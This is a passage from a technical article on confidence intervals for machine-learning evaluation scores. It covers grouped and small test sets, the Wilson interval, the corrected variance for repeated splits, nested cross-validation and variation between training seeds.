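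Anglin keeps to the test set itself and corrects for the number of groups. The method divides n by the design effect, reduces the result a little further to allow for having few groups, and uses it as the sample size in a formula suited to small samples. For the 40 patients this gives an interval from about 76% to 91%. In simulations with about 30 texts from each person and a true score of 0.90, an interval that ignored the grouping covered the truth about 65% of the time, while the corrected one was close to 95%. Anglin also tested a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws people and then draws again among each person's texts. With 20 people and about 30 texts each it reached 95% coverage where the cluster bootstrap reached 92%, but with only about three texts per person its intervals were wider than necessary. (Both bootstraps included a small-sample adjustment.)

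Some test sets have several levels of grouping. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) evaluates AI agents that operate a computer, with repeated attempts at each task configuration and several configurations for each app. In simulations based on these evaluations, intervals from a bootstrap that resampled only the attempts covered the true score for the whole suite 17% of the time. Resampling the configurations as well raised coverage to 56%, still far too low. A claim about apps in general requires resampling the apps too.

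Only some labels mark groups that the researcher should resample. To identify them, the researcher can check whether a new version of the test set would contain different groups. A new version would contain different patients, for example, but a mathematics test would probably still include algebra. Qiu divided MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each test set came from only 12 of these combinations, the results looked just like those for templates, and the design effect predicted the extra variation fairly well. When every test set had the same mix of combinations, ordinary intervals covered the true score 99% of the time.

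### Small test sets

Suppose a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly. Every resample then consists of 20 correct answers, so the bootstrap interval runs from 100% to 100%. The binomial formula gives the same result because 1 − p̂ is zero, and BCa can't widen the interval when all the resampled values are identical. Yet a model with a true accuracy of 95% would get 20 out of 20 about 36% of the time.

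The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the standard error from each possible true accuracy p instead of the observed accuracy p̂. It contains every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

When p̂ is 1, this simplifies to p ≥ n / (n + 1.96²). For 20 questions, the interval starts at 20/23.84, or 84%. In general, the centre of the Wilson interval is the accuracy the model would have had with about two more right answers and two more wrong ones. The older Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider. A Bayesian alternative starts by assuming that every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely, then updates this using the results.

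| Method | 20 of 20 right | 170 of 200 right |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial formula | 100–100% | 80–90% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 100–100% | 80–90% |
| Wilson | 84–100% | 79–89% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 83–100% | 79–90% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 84–100% | 79–89% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) responded to Miller's proposal with simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies treating an average as normally distributed.) They drew 100 true accuracies at random, generated 200 datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for each, and repeated this five times. Intervals from the usual formula and from the bootstrap both contained the true accuracy too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended coverage at every dataset size.

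The Bayesian intervals had an advantage in these simulations because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions and found that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual formula. The Wilson interval assumes no distribution for the true accuracy, and Anglin's simulations support it for fixed true values. At a true value of 0.95 with 20 examples, the percentile bootstrap covered the truth 66% of the time, and nearly all the failures were samples that scored 20 out of 20. The Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 points of the intended 95%, although it fell to 89% in the worst case.

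Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reached a similar conclusion with more kinds of data, including scores on a five-point scale and samples of real benchmark results. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost all cases, and Arawjo strongly advises against them below 100 examples. For right-or-wrong results, Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval. One bootstrap variant, which adds a little noise to each drawn score, kept its coverage on graded scores, but its intervals became wider than necessary as the sample grew. Arawjo disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues mainly about the best interval for comparing two models.

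No sharp boundary separates small test sets from large ones, and Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid naming one. Miller's formulas assume a large number of questions, so the dispute is mostly about what counts as large. The number of wrong answers is a better guide than the number of questions. With 200 questions and a true accuracy of 85%, a researcher can expect 30 errors, and all the methods in the table nearly agree. At a true accuracy of 99%, the expected number is two, and the model would make no errors on about 13% of test sets, giving a bootstrap interval of zero width. Since the Wilson interval is just as easy to compute, researchers may as well use it for accuracy on test sets of any size.

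F1 isn't a simple proportion, so methods for simple proportions don't work for it. Anglin proposes adding one imaginary example of each kind (a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct rejection) before resampling. In simulations where 10% of examples were positive, the ordinary percentile bootstrap rarely reached 90% coverage with 30 to 100 examples, and its coverage often stayed below 95% with up to 300. The adjusted version's coverage was almost always at or near 95%. The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for F1 also adds one to each of the four counts, so the two proposals are similar in practice.

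### What the interval covers

Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of questions. The bootstrap interval relies on the same assumption. If we repeatedly drew 200 new test examples from the same source and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain e(g), the true error of this one trained model (or its true accuracy, if the paper reports accuracy). Everything else stays fixed, including the model's weights, the prompt and the scoring method. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) states such a limit explicitly: its Wilson intervals "describe sampling over trials, not how much a rate varies across label settings".

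The interval is too narrow for drawing conclusions about the learning method, as readers often do, because the test-set bootstrap accounts only for the choice of test examples. In *Inference for the Generalization Error* (2003), Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio argued that a significance test for learning algorithms must also account for the choice of training set. Otherwise, it can badly underestimate the variance and make a new algorithm look better when it isn't.

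This matters more when the test set is large. Suppose that the true accuracies of a method's models have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, which is roughly what the resplits in the running example imply. With 200 test examples, the interval of 5 points either way would contain the method's expected accuracy about 91% of the time. With 20,000 test examples, the interval shrinks to half a point either way, so it gives a more precise estimate of the trained model's accuracy. But the models vary as much as before, so the interval would contain the method's expected accuracy only about 27% of the time.

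The training variation can also be much larger than 1.4 points. When Yuan and Zobel retrained their language models with 100 different seeds, the standard deviation of F1 exceeded 0.075 in 9 of 11 cases. Their bootstrap standard errors for F1 were mostly 0.015 or less, so using these as error bars for the method would understate the training variation by a factor of five or more.

A paper should therefore state what the researchers resampled and what they held fixed. Miller recommends giving the number of questions and, if they come in groups, the number of groups. For the 40 patients with five scans each, a paper could print:

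> The trained model classified 85% of the 200 official test scans correctly (standard error 3.7 points; 95% interval 78–92%, from 10,000 bootstrap resamples of the 40 test patients). The interval reflects the choice of test patients but not variation between training runs, since we trained the model once.

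## Repeating random train-test splits

Random resplitting retrains a learning method on many different parts of one dataset. It takes more computation than a test-set bootstrap, and its error bar is harder to calculate because the splits share examples.

### The procedure

1. Before training anything, fix the number of training examples n₁, the number of test examples n₂ and the number of splits J.
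2. Draw n₂ examples at random as the test part. The remaining n₁ examples are the training part.
3. Make every choice that depends on data inside the training part. This covers the hyperparameters, early stopping, the selection of input variables and the averages used to rescale them.
4. Train the model for this split with the chosen settings and a new seed.
5. Score the model once on the test part and save the score.
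6. Go back to step 2, starting again from the whole dataset, until there are J scores. Compute their average and their standard deviation S.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Suppose a researcher uses all 1,000 examples to pick the 20 most predictive of 5,000 input variables before splitting the data. The answers in every test part have then influenced every model, so all J scores will be too high. Tuning is part of the method, so it may pick different settings on different splits. But if the researcher uses the J test scores to choose a setting, the best setting's average score is only a validation score.

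As Nadeau and Bengio note, the average is an unbiased estimate of the expected error at training size n₁, so it usually slightly overestimates the error of a final model trained on all the data.

### K-fold cross-validation and out-of-bootstrap sampling

Five-fold cross-validation on 1,000 examples also trains on 800 and tests on 200 each time, but its five test parts don't overlap, so every example is tested exactly once. With ten random resplits, an example has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of never appearing in a test part, while others appear four or five times. Cross-validation therefore spreads a given number of training runs more evenly over the data. Resplitting lets the researcher choose J and n₂ separately, whereas adding folds in cross-validation always makes the test parts smaller.

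Out-of-bootstrap sampling draws n examples with replacement from a dataset of n, trains a model on them, and tests it on the examples that were never drawn. The chance that a given example is never drawn is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 0.368 unless n is very small. With 1,000 examples, each model trains on about 632 different examples, some of them several times, and is tested on the other 368 or so. If the researcher splits the training set again to tune the model, all copies of an example have to stay on the same side of that split. Otherwise a model can score well in validation by memorising examples it was trained on.

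Training on only 632 different examples makes the error estimate pessimistic. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, review a remedy that Efron and Tibshirani proposed in 1997, the .632+ bootstrap. It takes a weighted average of the out-of-bootstrap error and the training error, meaning the error of a model on the same data that it was trained on. The weight on the out-of-bootstrap error is

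w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368 × R)

where R measures overfitting. It is the gap between the out-of-bootstrap error and the training error, divided by the gap between the error of predictions matched to answers at random and the training error. Suppose these three errors are 18%, 2% and 50%. Then R is 16/48, w is 0.72 and the estimate is 0.72 × 18% + 0.28 × 2%, or about 13.5%. A model that overfits completely has R = 1 and w = 1, so its flattering training error gets no weight.

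### Why dividing by the square root of J is wrong

The obvious standard error, S/√J, is too small because the scores aren't independent. If the 1,000 examples happen to include many easy ones, all J scores go up together. A shift common to every score doesn't change the differences between them, so the researcher can't detect it from their spread.

Nadeau and Bengio make this exact in a short lemma. Imagine repeating the whole experiment on fresh datasets. Write s for the variance of the score on one split and r for the correlation between the scores on two splits of the same dataset. The variance of the average Ū is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by J²:

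Var(Ū) = (1/J²) × [ Js + J(J − 1)rs ] = s × [ r + (1 − r)/J ]

The sample variance S² measures how far the scores lie from their own average. Its expected value is

E[S²] = J/(J − 1) × [ s − Var(Ū) ] = s(1 − r)

So the expected value of S²/J is s(1 − r)/J, which omits the term sr. As J grows, S²/J shrinks towards zero, but the true variance of the average never drops below sr. A researcher who used S/√J could make the error bar as short as desired by running more splits, without collecting new examples.

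### The corrected variance

Dividing Var(Ū) by E[S²] gives the factor that turns the sample variance into an unbiased estimate of the variance of the average:

Var(Ū) / E[S²] = 1/J + r/(1 − r)

The problem is that r is unknown. The spread of the scores gives only the product s(1 − r), which is the same for many combinations of s and r.

Nadeau and Bengio therefore substitute an approximate value. They suppose that the loss on a test example depends on that example and on the size of the training set, but not on which examples the training set contains. Each score is then just an average of fixed losses over a random test part, and two scores are correlated only because their test parts overlap. Two random test parts of n₂ examples, drawn from n = n₁ + n₂, have n₂²/n examples in common on average. If single losses have variance v, each score has variance v/n₂, and the covariance of two scores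 is

(n₂²/n) × v/n₂² = v/n

The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, so r = n₂/n, or n₂/(n₁ + n₂). For splits of 800 and 200, two test parts share 40 examples on average and r is 0.2. Putting this value into the factor above gives r/(1 − r) = n₂/n₁, and so

corrected variance = (1/J + n₂/n₁) × S²

The square root of this is the standard error of the average. For a 95% interval, the researcher multiplies it by the critical value of Student's t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty in S. The critical value is 2.26 for ten splits and 2.06 for 25.

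The approximation is good when a method's predictions change little from one training set to another, as with a linear model with few inputs and plenty of data. For less stable methods, the true r can be higher or lower than n₂/n. Two training sets of 800 examples share about 640 of them, so the resulting models tend to be good or bad together, which raises r and makes the corrected interval too narrow. Using a new seed for every split lowers r, because it adds variation that the splits don't share.

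Bates and colleagues criticise corrections of this kind for relying only on sample sizes and summary statistics of the errors. The problem comes from a covariance that these formulas don't estimate, so the criticism is fair in theory. How much it matters in practice depends on how close n₂/n usually is to the real correlation, which only experiments can show.

### Ten splits of the running example

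Suppose the researcher tries another learning method on the 1,000 examples of the running example, with ten random splits into 800 and 200. The test accuracies, in percent, are

85.0, 82.0, 87.0, 83.5, 80.0, 86.5, 85.0, 89.0, 83.0, 85.0

Their average is 84.6 and their standard deviation is 2.6 points.

| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the average | S² × 1/10 | S² × (1/10 + 200/800) |
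| Standard error | 0.82 points | 1.54 points |
| 95% interval | 84.6 ± 1.9 | 84.6 ± 3.5 |

If r is 0.2, the uncorrected interval would contain the method's expected accuracy only about 74% of the time. Most of the corrected variance comes from the term 200/800, which doesn't depend on J, so even with unlimited splits the standard error would be 2.6 × √0.25, or 1.3 points.

Scores on splits of one dataset vary a little less than scores on separate datasets would. Since S² estimates s(1 − r), the variance of a single score on fresh data is about 2.6²/0.8, which gives a standard deviation of 2.9 points rather than 2.6.

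The ratio of the two standard errors grows with the number of splits. For the 50 splits in Smola's repeated ten-fold cross-validation, it is √(1 + 50/9), or about 2.6. Test parts from the same round don't overlap, so for a stable method the formula should make the error bars slightly too wide in this case.

### Nadeau and Bengio's simulations

To check whether the correction works, Nadeau and Bengio needed far more data than each test would use, so they drew 500 samples of 300 examples from a letter-recognition dataset of 20,000. On each sample, they trained a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new example the label of the most similar training example. They then tested hypotheses about the tree's expected error and about the difference between the two methods.

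They judged each test by its size, which is how often it rejects a true hypothesis, and its power, which is how often it rejects a false one. They set every test to have a size of 10%.

Two of the five tests rejected true hypotheses much too often. One used a single split and ignored training variation, and the other used 15 splits with the uncorrected variance. Nadeau and Bengio call the size of the uncorrected test "ridiculously high". In one version of the experiment, they trained on 150 examples and tested on 30, so by their formula the uncorrected standard error is about half what it should be. If r equals n₂/n, the test would reject a true hypothesis about 39% of the time.

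The corrected test had a size close to 10%, as did the other two. One of these, Dietterich's 5×2 cv test, splits the data in half five times and, each time, trains on each half and tests on the other. It had little power. It uses all ten results to estimate the variance but only one to estimate the error, so it loses the benefit of averaging. The corrected test had more power even when Nadeau and Bengio made it discard 40% of the data so that every test would train on the same number of examples.

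They also invented the remaining test, the conservative Z, which avoids guessing r. The researcher divides the dataset into two random halves, runs the resplitting procedure separately within each half and records the two averages. Because the halves share no examples, the averages are independent, and half their squared difference is an unbiased estimate of the variance of one such average. The researcher repeats this with new halves and averages the estimates. In the running example, each half has 500 examples, so a test part of 200 leaves only 300 for training. Results from smaller training sets probably vary more, so the method is likely to overestimate the variance, hence its name. It needs several times as many training runs as the corrected variance. With 90% of the data used for training, the two methods had about equal power, and their false-positive rates were at or slightly below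 the intended level.

These results support the correction for two simple classifiers on one kind of data. Later researchers examined, on a much larger scale, whether it also holds for other methods and datasets.

### Why cross-validation has no unbiased variance estimate

K-fold cross-validation does not avoid the approximation, even though its test parts never overlap. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no formula using only the test losses from one round of cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of the variance for every possible distribution of the data.

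The argument starts from the structure of the losses. Let there be K folds of m examples, so that n = Km, and let eᵢ be the loss on example i when its fold is the test part. The cross-validation estimate is the average of all n losses. By symmetry, only three quantities determine its variance. A single loss has variance σ². Two losses in the same fold have covariance ω, because they come from the same model. Two losses in different folds have covariance γ, because their models trained on overlapping data and because each fold belongs to the training set of the other. Adding everything up gives

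Var(CV) = σ²/n + (m − 1)ω/n + (n − m)γ/n

For five-fold cross-validation on 1,000 examples, the variance is σ²/1000 + 0.199ω + 0.8γ. The covariances ω and γ have far larger coefficients than σ², so even tiny values matter. If ω were zero, a correlation of only 0.00125 between losses in different folds would double the variance.

Bengio and Grandvalet then show that an unbiased estimate would have to be a weighted sum of products eᵢeⱼ. Let μ be the expected loss. The expected value of such a product is σ² + μ² if i and j are the same example, ω + μ² if they are different examples in the same fold, and γ + μ² if they are in different folds. Let a, b and c be the total weights on these three kinds of product. To reproduce the variance formula, the weights must be

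a = 1/n, b = (m − 1)/n, c = (n − m)/n

These weights add up to 1. But the variance doesn't contain μ², so the weights must also add up to 0 for μ² to cancel, which is impossible.

Intuitively, one round of cross-validation produces one average, and nobody can estimate how much a quantity varies from a single observation of it. Running cross-validation again with new folds doesn't help, because the new average comes from the same examples. The bias can also be large, since Bengio and Grandvalet showed that γ can be as large as σ². The theorem doesn't apply when there are several separate datasets. Losses from different datasets are independent, so γ is known to be zero and an unbiased estimate exists.

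Bengio and Grandvalet fitted linear regressions with 30 inputs using ten-fold cross-validation. On data without outliers, γ contributed a lot to the variance when the sample was small and little when it was large, because all the training sets then produced nearly the same model. When they drew 5% of the examples from a distribution with 100 times the variance, γ contributed about as much as σ², even with 20 times as many examples as inputs. Ignoring the dependence can therefore introduce an error about as large as the variance itself.

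### Changing what the interval covers

Researchers have since found ways around the theorem, either by aiming at a different estimand or by training extra models. Bayle and colleagues (2020) changed the estimand. As Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues explain, their interval is for the average true error of the K models that cross-validation trained:

[ e(g₁) + … + e(g_K) ] / K

For this target, the simplest formula for the standard error is valid in large samples. It divides the standard deviation of the n losses by √n, as though the losses were independent. If five-fold cross-validation gets 846 of the 1,000 examples right, the standard error is √(0.846 × 0.154/1000), or 1.1 percentage points. The resulting interval is narrower than the corrected one because it treats the five models as fixed. Like the interval from a test-set bootstrap, it accounts for the choice of test examples but not for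 how much the models would differ if trained on new data.

The proof requires the method to be stable, and Bates and colleagues caution that it may not be with small samples or many inputs. People also seldom want to know the average error of five models they will discard. Austern and Zhou (2020) proved that another interval is valid for the method's expected error at the training size that cross-validation uses. Their variance estimate repeats cross-validation on half the data, exchanging one example at a time for one from the other half. With five folds and 1,000 examples, this takes about 2,500 training runs. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues found that the published formula was missing a constant, which made the intervals about 1.4 times too wide.

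### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues tested the simple formula for computing intervals for a model's true error. With 90 examples of 1,000 inputs each and a sparse logistic regression (a classifier that ignores most inputs), intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals should have been about 1.6 times as wide.

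Their remedy is to observe how far cross-validation estimates fall from errors on data that the cross-validation never used:

1. Divide the data into K folds and set one aside.
2. Run cross-validation on the other K − 1 folds to get an error estimate.
3. Train one model on all of those K − 1 folds and measure its error on the fold set aside.
4. Square the difference between the two errors.
5. Subtract the test-sampling noise of the fold set aside, which is the variance of its losses divided by their number.
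6. Repeat this for every fold and for many random divisions into folds, then average the results.

The average estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation, and its square root replaces the standard error. Step 5 is necessary because the held-out fold gives only a noisy measurement of the model's true error. Suppose cross-validation estimates an error of 15% and the model gets 19 of 100 examples wrong in the held-out fold. The squared difference is 16 squared percentage points, but noise in a fold of that size accounts for about 15.4. Subtracting the noise leaves a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers, which will sometimes be negative, so the method needs many repetitions.

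Nested cross-validation is consistent with Bengio and Grandvalet's result because it trains additional models and its estimate is unbiased only for a dataset one fold smaller. The researcher approximates the value for the full dataset by rescaling this estimate. Bates and colleagues also rule out implausible results by keeping the standard error between the value for n independent losses and √K times that value.

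They aimed the interval at the true error of the particular model trained on all the data, because they could find a way to estimate the squared distance from that error but not from the method's average error. They chose this target even though they also proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation is a better guide to the average error. The table shows how often 90% intervals missed the model's true error in their simulations.

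| Setting | Simple interval | Nested interval | Width of nested relative to simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 100 examples, 20 inputs, hard problem | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Same, easier problem | 14% | 5% | 1.47 |
| Sparse logistic regression, 200 examples, 1,000 inputs | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Sparse linear regression, 50 examples, 500 inputs | 22% | 12% | 1.27 |
| Sparse linear regression, 100 examples, 500 inputs | 27% | 5% | 1.89 |

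The nested intervals come much closer to the intended 10%, and in most rows they are conservative. They are also narrower than intervals from a single split that holds out a fifth of the data for testing, which were more than twice as wide as the simple ones. But computing the nested intervals with ten folds and 200 random divisions requires 20,000 training runs, which is feasible for a linear model but not for most neural networks.

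*Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation* (2022) extends these results to the Cox model, a standard regression model for survival times. The simple intervals were again too narrow, while the nested ones reached the intended coverage but needed many repetitions when there were more inputs than patients.

### Thirteen methods compared

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues compared 13 kinds of interval on 19 classification and regression problems. They needed to know the true errors, so they used simulated data, much of it modelled on real datasets, apart from one very large physics dataset. For most combinations of problem, learning method and sample size, they generated 500 datasets of 100 to 10,000 examples each and used another 100,000 examples to measure the true error of every model. The experiment took more than 135 years of processor time.

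They first discarded methods whose 95% intervals had an average coverage below 85% or were about twice as wide as necessary. They then examined how coverage changed with sample size, which left five methods: the corrected variance, the conservative Z, nested cross-validation, the interval of Bayle and colleagues, and a plain interval from a single split. None of the five is a bootstrap method. They dropped Dietterich's 5×2 cv partly because it trains on only half the data. Its coverage fell sharply as the datasets grew for random forests, which keep improving with more examples.

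The single split did surprisingly well, with coverage about four percentage points too low when it trained on 90% of the data, but its intervals were much wider than those from repeated splits. The interval of Bayle and colleagues was narrow and covered its own target reliably. As an interval for the true error of a model trained on all the data, it was somewhat too narrow, and it did badly with decision trees, especially with many folds. That would be expected, because the interval leaves out training variation and decision trees are unstable.

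| Dataset | Recommended method | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 100 examples | Nested cross-validation, 5 folds, at least 25 repetitions | 625 or more |
| Up to about 100 examples | Conservative Z, 25 pairs of halves, at least 10 splits each | 510 or more |
| Larger | Corrected variance, 90% for training, at least 25 splits | 25 or more |
| Larger | Conservative Z, 10 pairs of halves, 5 splits each | 105 |

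On larger datasets, the corrected variance is the simplest of these methods and one of the best. The conservative Z had very slightly better coverage, but it takes four times as many training runs and gives wider intervals. Both need only one score per split, so in principle they also work for F1 and AUC. Nested cross-validation doesn't work for those metrics because it needs a separate loss for every example. The corrected variance also did well with tuned neural networks and boosted trees, while nested cross-validation with only three repetitions did noticeably worse, particularly for the neural networks.

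Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues found that 90% was the only sensible share of the data to use for training with the corrected variance, and that coverage was worse at 80%. They attribute this mainly to bias, because they checked the intervals against the error of models trained on all the data, and models trained on 80% of it are usually worse. The researcher in the running example can avoid this bias by claiming only to estimate the method's accuracy with 800 training examples. For a claim about training on all 1,000, splits of 900 and 100 are better. Scores on 100 test examples vary more, but n₂/n₁ falls from 1/4 to 1/9, so with 25 splits the standard error would be about 1.4 points for either split size.

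The comparison by Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues used datasets of at most 10,000 examples, and its classification problems had only two classes. Every method did very poorly on three regression problems with extreme outliers or strongly correlated inputs, and the researchers left these problems out of their main averages. None of the 13 methods was designed for random training, and even the best tended to do worse when training involved more randomness, which often came from tuning on a limited budget.

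### Reporting the result

Readers can't check the correction without knowing n₁, n₂ and J, so a paper should give all three, along with the standard deviation across splits. It should also state whether the researcher repeated the tuning on every split and which variance formula the interval uses. For the ten splits in the example, a paper could print:

> Mean test accuracy over 10 random splits was 84.6%, with a standard deviation across splits of 2.6 points. Each split had 800 training and 200 test examples, and tuning was repeated inside each training set. The 95% interval for the method's expected accuracy with 800 training examples is 81.1–88.1%, based on the Nadeau-Bengio corrected variance and a t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom.

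## Repeating runs on a fixed split

Deep-learning researchers often keep the predefined split, train the model several times with different seeds, and report the average score and its spread, without bootstrapping the test set or resplitting the data. This keeps the scores comparable with earlier ones on the same test set, but the error bar doesn't reflect the choice of test examples, which is often the largest source of uncertainty.

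Suppose the researcher in the running example trains five classifiers on the official 800 training examples and changes only the seed. The classifiers get 168, 169, 170, 171 and 172 of the 200 test examples right. The scores average 85.0% and have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Dividing by √5 gives about 0.4, so the paper reports "85.0 ± 0.4". But a single score on 200 examples has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the researcher scored all five classifiers on the same examples. If the test set happens to be easy, all five scores are too high, and the spread between them doesn't show this.

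A 95% interval based only on the five scores runs from 84% to 86%. If the researcher repeated the experiment on new test sets of 200 examples, such intervals would contain the average accuracy of these classifiers only about 30% of the time.

### How large each source of variation is

In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues measured the sources of variation one at a time on five deep-learning tasks: classifying small photographs, outlining objects in images, two language tasks, and predicting whether protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source, they trained 200 models, varying only that source. To measure variation from tuning, they repeated each of three kinds of automatic search 20 times.

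Resampling the data caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much. The order of the training examples caused about as much as the initial weights, and so did tuning, on average. Resampling changes the training and test examples together, so this result alone doesn't show which matters more. On the three classification tasks, however, the spread from resampling was close to what the binomial formula predicts from the size of the test set, so most of it probably came from the limited number of test examples.

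They also compared several ways of spending 100 training runs. Whatever the researcher holds fixed affects every run in the same way, which makes the scores correlated. As with resplits of one dataset, averaging then reduces the variance only up to a point. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of any number of runs is no more precise than the average of two independent ones. Varying more sources of variation makes individual scores more variable but less correlated, which can make their average more precise.

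| What changes between the 100 runs | Computing time | Equivalent number of fully independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights only | 21 hours | 2 at best |
| Data split only | 21 hours | 2 to 10, depending on the task |
| Everything except tuning | 21 hours | 2 to 100, depending on the task |
| Everything, with tuning repeated | 1,070 hours | 100 |

Repeating the tuning takes much more compute because every run needs its own search. If a search takes T trainings, k runs take k × T trainings instead of k + T. Varying everything else takes no more compute than varying the initial weights, so a researcher who can change the split gains precision without extra training. However, the "fully independent" runs in the table still share one dataset, so a claim about the method's error on new data needs the corrected variance.

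These results are from 2021, and the networks were small by today's standards. Newer experiments confirm that the choice of test examples matters a great deal, but also show that the seed's effect varies enormously between methods.

### Twenty seeds or twenty splits

More seeds can't remove the error that every run on a split shares. Eve and colleagues put this into a formula by dividing test-sampling noise into that shared part, A₁, and a run-specific part, A₂, which comes from which test examples a particular run gets wrong. Averaging over K runs on one split leaves a noise variance of

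A₁ + A₂/K

To compare new seeds with resplits on the same computing budget, they simulated 1,000 small regression datasets, each with 100 training examples. On each dataset they trained 20 models on a single split with different seeds, and another 20 each on its own random resplit. For each set of 20, they calculated the gap between the average test score and the models' average true error, measured on 100,000 other examples. The standard deviation of this gap was lower with resplits by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0 for every method they tried.

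The run-specific share of the noise was zero for ridge regression, which is deterministic, and 1% for a large ensemble of decision trees, which averages out its randomness. It was 55% for a small neural network and 65% for ridge regression on randomly generated features. By the formula above, 20 runs on a fixed split would leave the variance unchanged for plain ridge regression and reduce it to 48% of its original size for the neural network. Even for the method with random features, 20 seeds reduced the noise only as much as a test set 2.3 times as large would, while 20 resplits reduced it as much as one 9.3 times as large (a ratio that Eve and colleagues call the sample gain).

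The comparison probably understates the advantage of resplitting for a claim about a method, because it subtracts each model's own true error. This removes training variation from the results, some of which resplitting would have averaged out. However, the datasets were simulated and had few examples. With a very large test set, A₁ is small, so resplitting helps less.

### Lucky seeds and better models

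Jordan (2024) argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* that much of the spread in scores between seeds is another form of test-sampling noise rather than a difference in quality between the trained models.

In the running example, suppose all five classifiers agree on 190 of the test examples, and each classifier is equally likely to be right or wrong on each of the other ten, depending on its seed. The number of right answers then has a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.25), or about 1.6, which is 0.8 percentage points. Ten borderline examples can therefore produce the whole spread, even if all five classifiers would do equally well on an unlimited supply of new examples.

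Jordan trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. Its average accuracy was 94.42%, but some seeds reached more than 95%. Jordan divided the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of the runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other, so choosing a seed for its high test accuracy gains almost nothing on new images.

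Jordan also derived an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy between runs:

τ² = n/(n − 1) × [ V − w/n ]

Here V is the variance of the test score between runs, and n is the number of test examples. The quantity w is the variance between runs of a single example's result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over all the examples. If the runs differ only by independent luck on each example, V equals w/n on average and τ² is zero. In the running example, the results on 10 of the 200 examples are coin flips, so w is 0.0125. Then w/n is 0.0000625, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.8 points and accounts for all of V.

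| Training | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full training | 0.15 points | 0.03 points |
| CIFAR-10, stopped very early | 0.56 points | 0.52 points |
| Fine-tuning BERT-Base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| Fine-tuning BERT-Large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

The table supports Jordan's argument for fully trained networks, but it contains two clear exceptions. Networks that have barely begun to train differ in quality, and so do fine-tuned copies of BERT-Large, which sometimes fail to learn the task. Jordan also found that when the test images were of a different kind from the training images, the variance in true accuracy was at least six times as large as on the standard ImageNet validation set. A benchmark with an official split by hospital or by date may have the same problem, so a small spread on an ordinary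 test set doesn't guarantee a small spread on such a benchmark.

For two-class problems, Jordan derived a formula for estimating the variance between runs from a single run. The variance should be about e/(2n), where e is the error rate. The formula fitted 511 tasks built from CIFAR-10 very closely. It assumes that the runs are collectively calibrated, meaning that among images that 30% of the networks classify as cats, about 30% are cats. In the running example, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Five classifiers with a spread of only 0.8 points would agree with one another more than Jordan's networks do.

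Yuan and Zobel's results are a harder test of the argument. If errors are independent between examples, the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds can't exceed the binomial standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the average accuracy and n is the number of test examples. Yuan and Zobel trained the language model XLNet with 100 seeds to classify the sentiment of financial news. Its accuracy averaged 78% on 969 test sentences, so independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points, but the observed standard deviation was 10 points. In seven of their 11 combinations of language model and task, the standard deviation was between about 1.8 and 10 times the binomial limit for that combination.

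These models therefore differed in quality. Failed training runs are a likely reason, since Eve and colleagues also saw them when they fine-tuned a related model, XLM-RoBERTa, on the Yelp reviews. Most of their runs did well, but a few had very low scores. Jordan's conclusion holds when training is stable, and researchers can check this by calculating τ² or by comparing the spread with the binomial limit.

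In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues used a fixed test set to score models trained from different seeds, so the share of variance they attribute to initial weights includes the run-specific part of the test-sampling noise. The real differences in quality between their models may have been smaller than that share suggests.

### One error bar for runs and test examples

A researcher who has trained several models can combine both sources in one standard error. The calculation needs the result of every run on every test example:

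1. For each test example, average the results of the K runs. With five runs, the average is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.
2. Calculate the variance of these n averages and call it B.
3. Calculate τ² with Jordan's formula. If it comes out negative, use zero.
4. Combine them:

variance of the average score = B/n + τ²/K

The term B/n covers the choice of test examples, including the run-specific luck that remains after averaging. The term τ²/K covers real differences between the trained models. It is needed separately because a run that is better on every example raises all n averages equally and leaves B unchanged. Adding V/K instead would count the run-specific luck twice.

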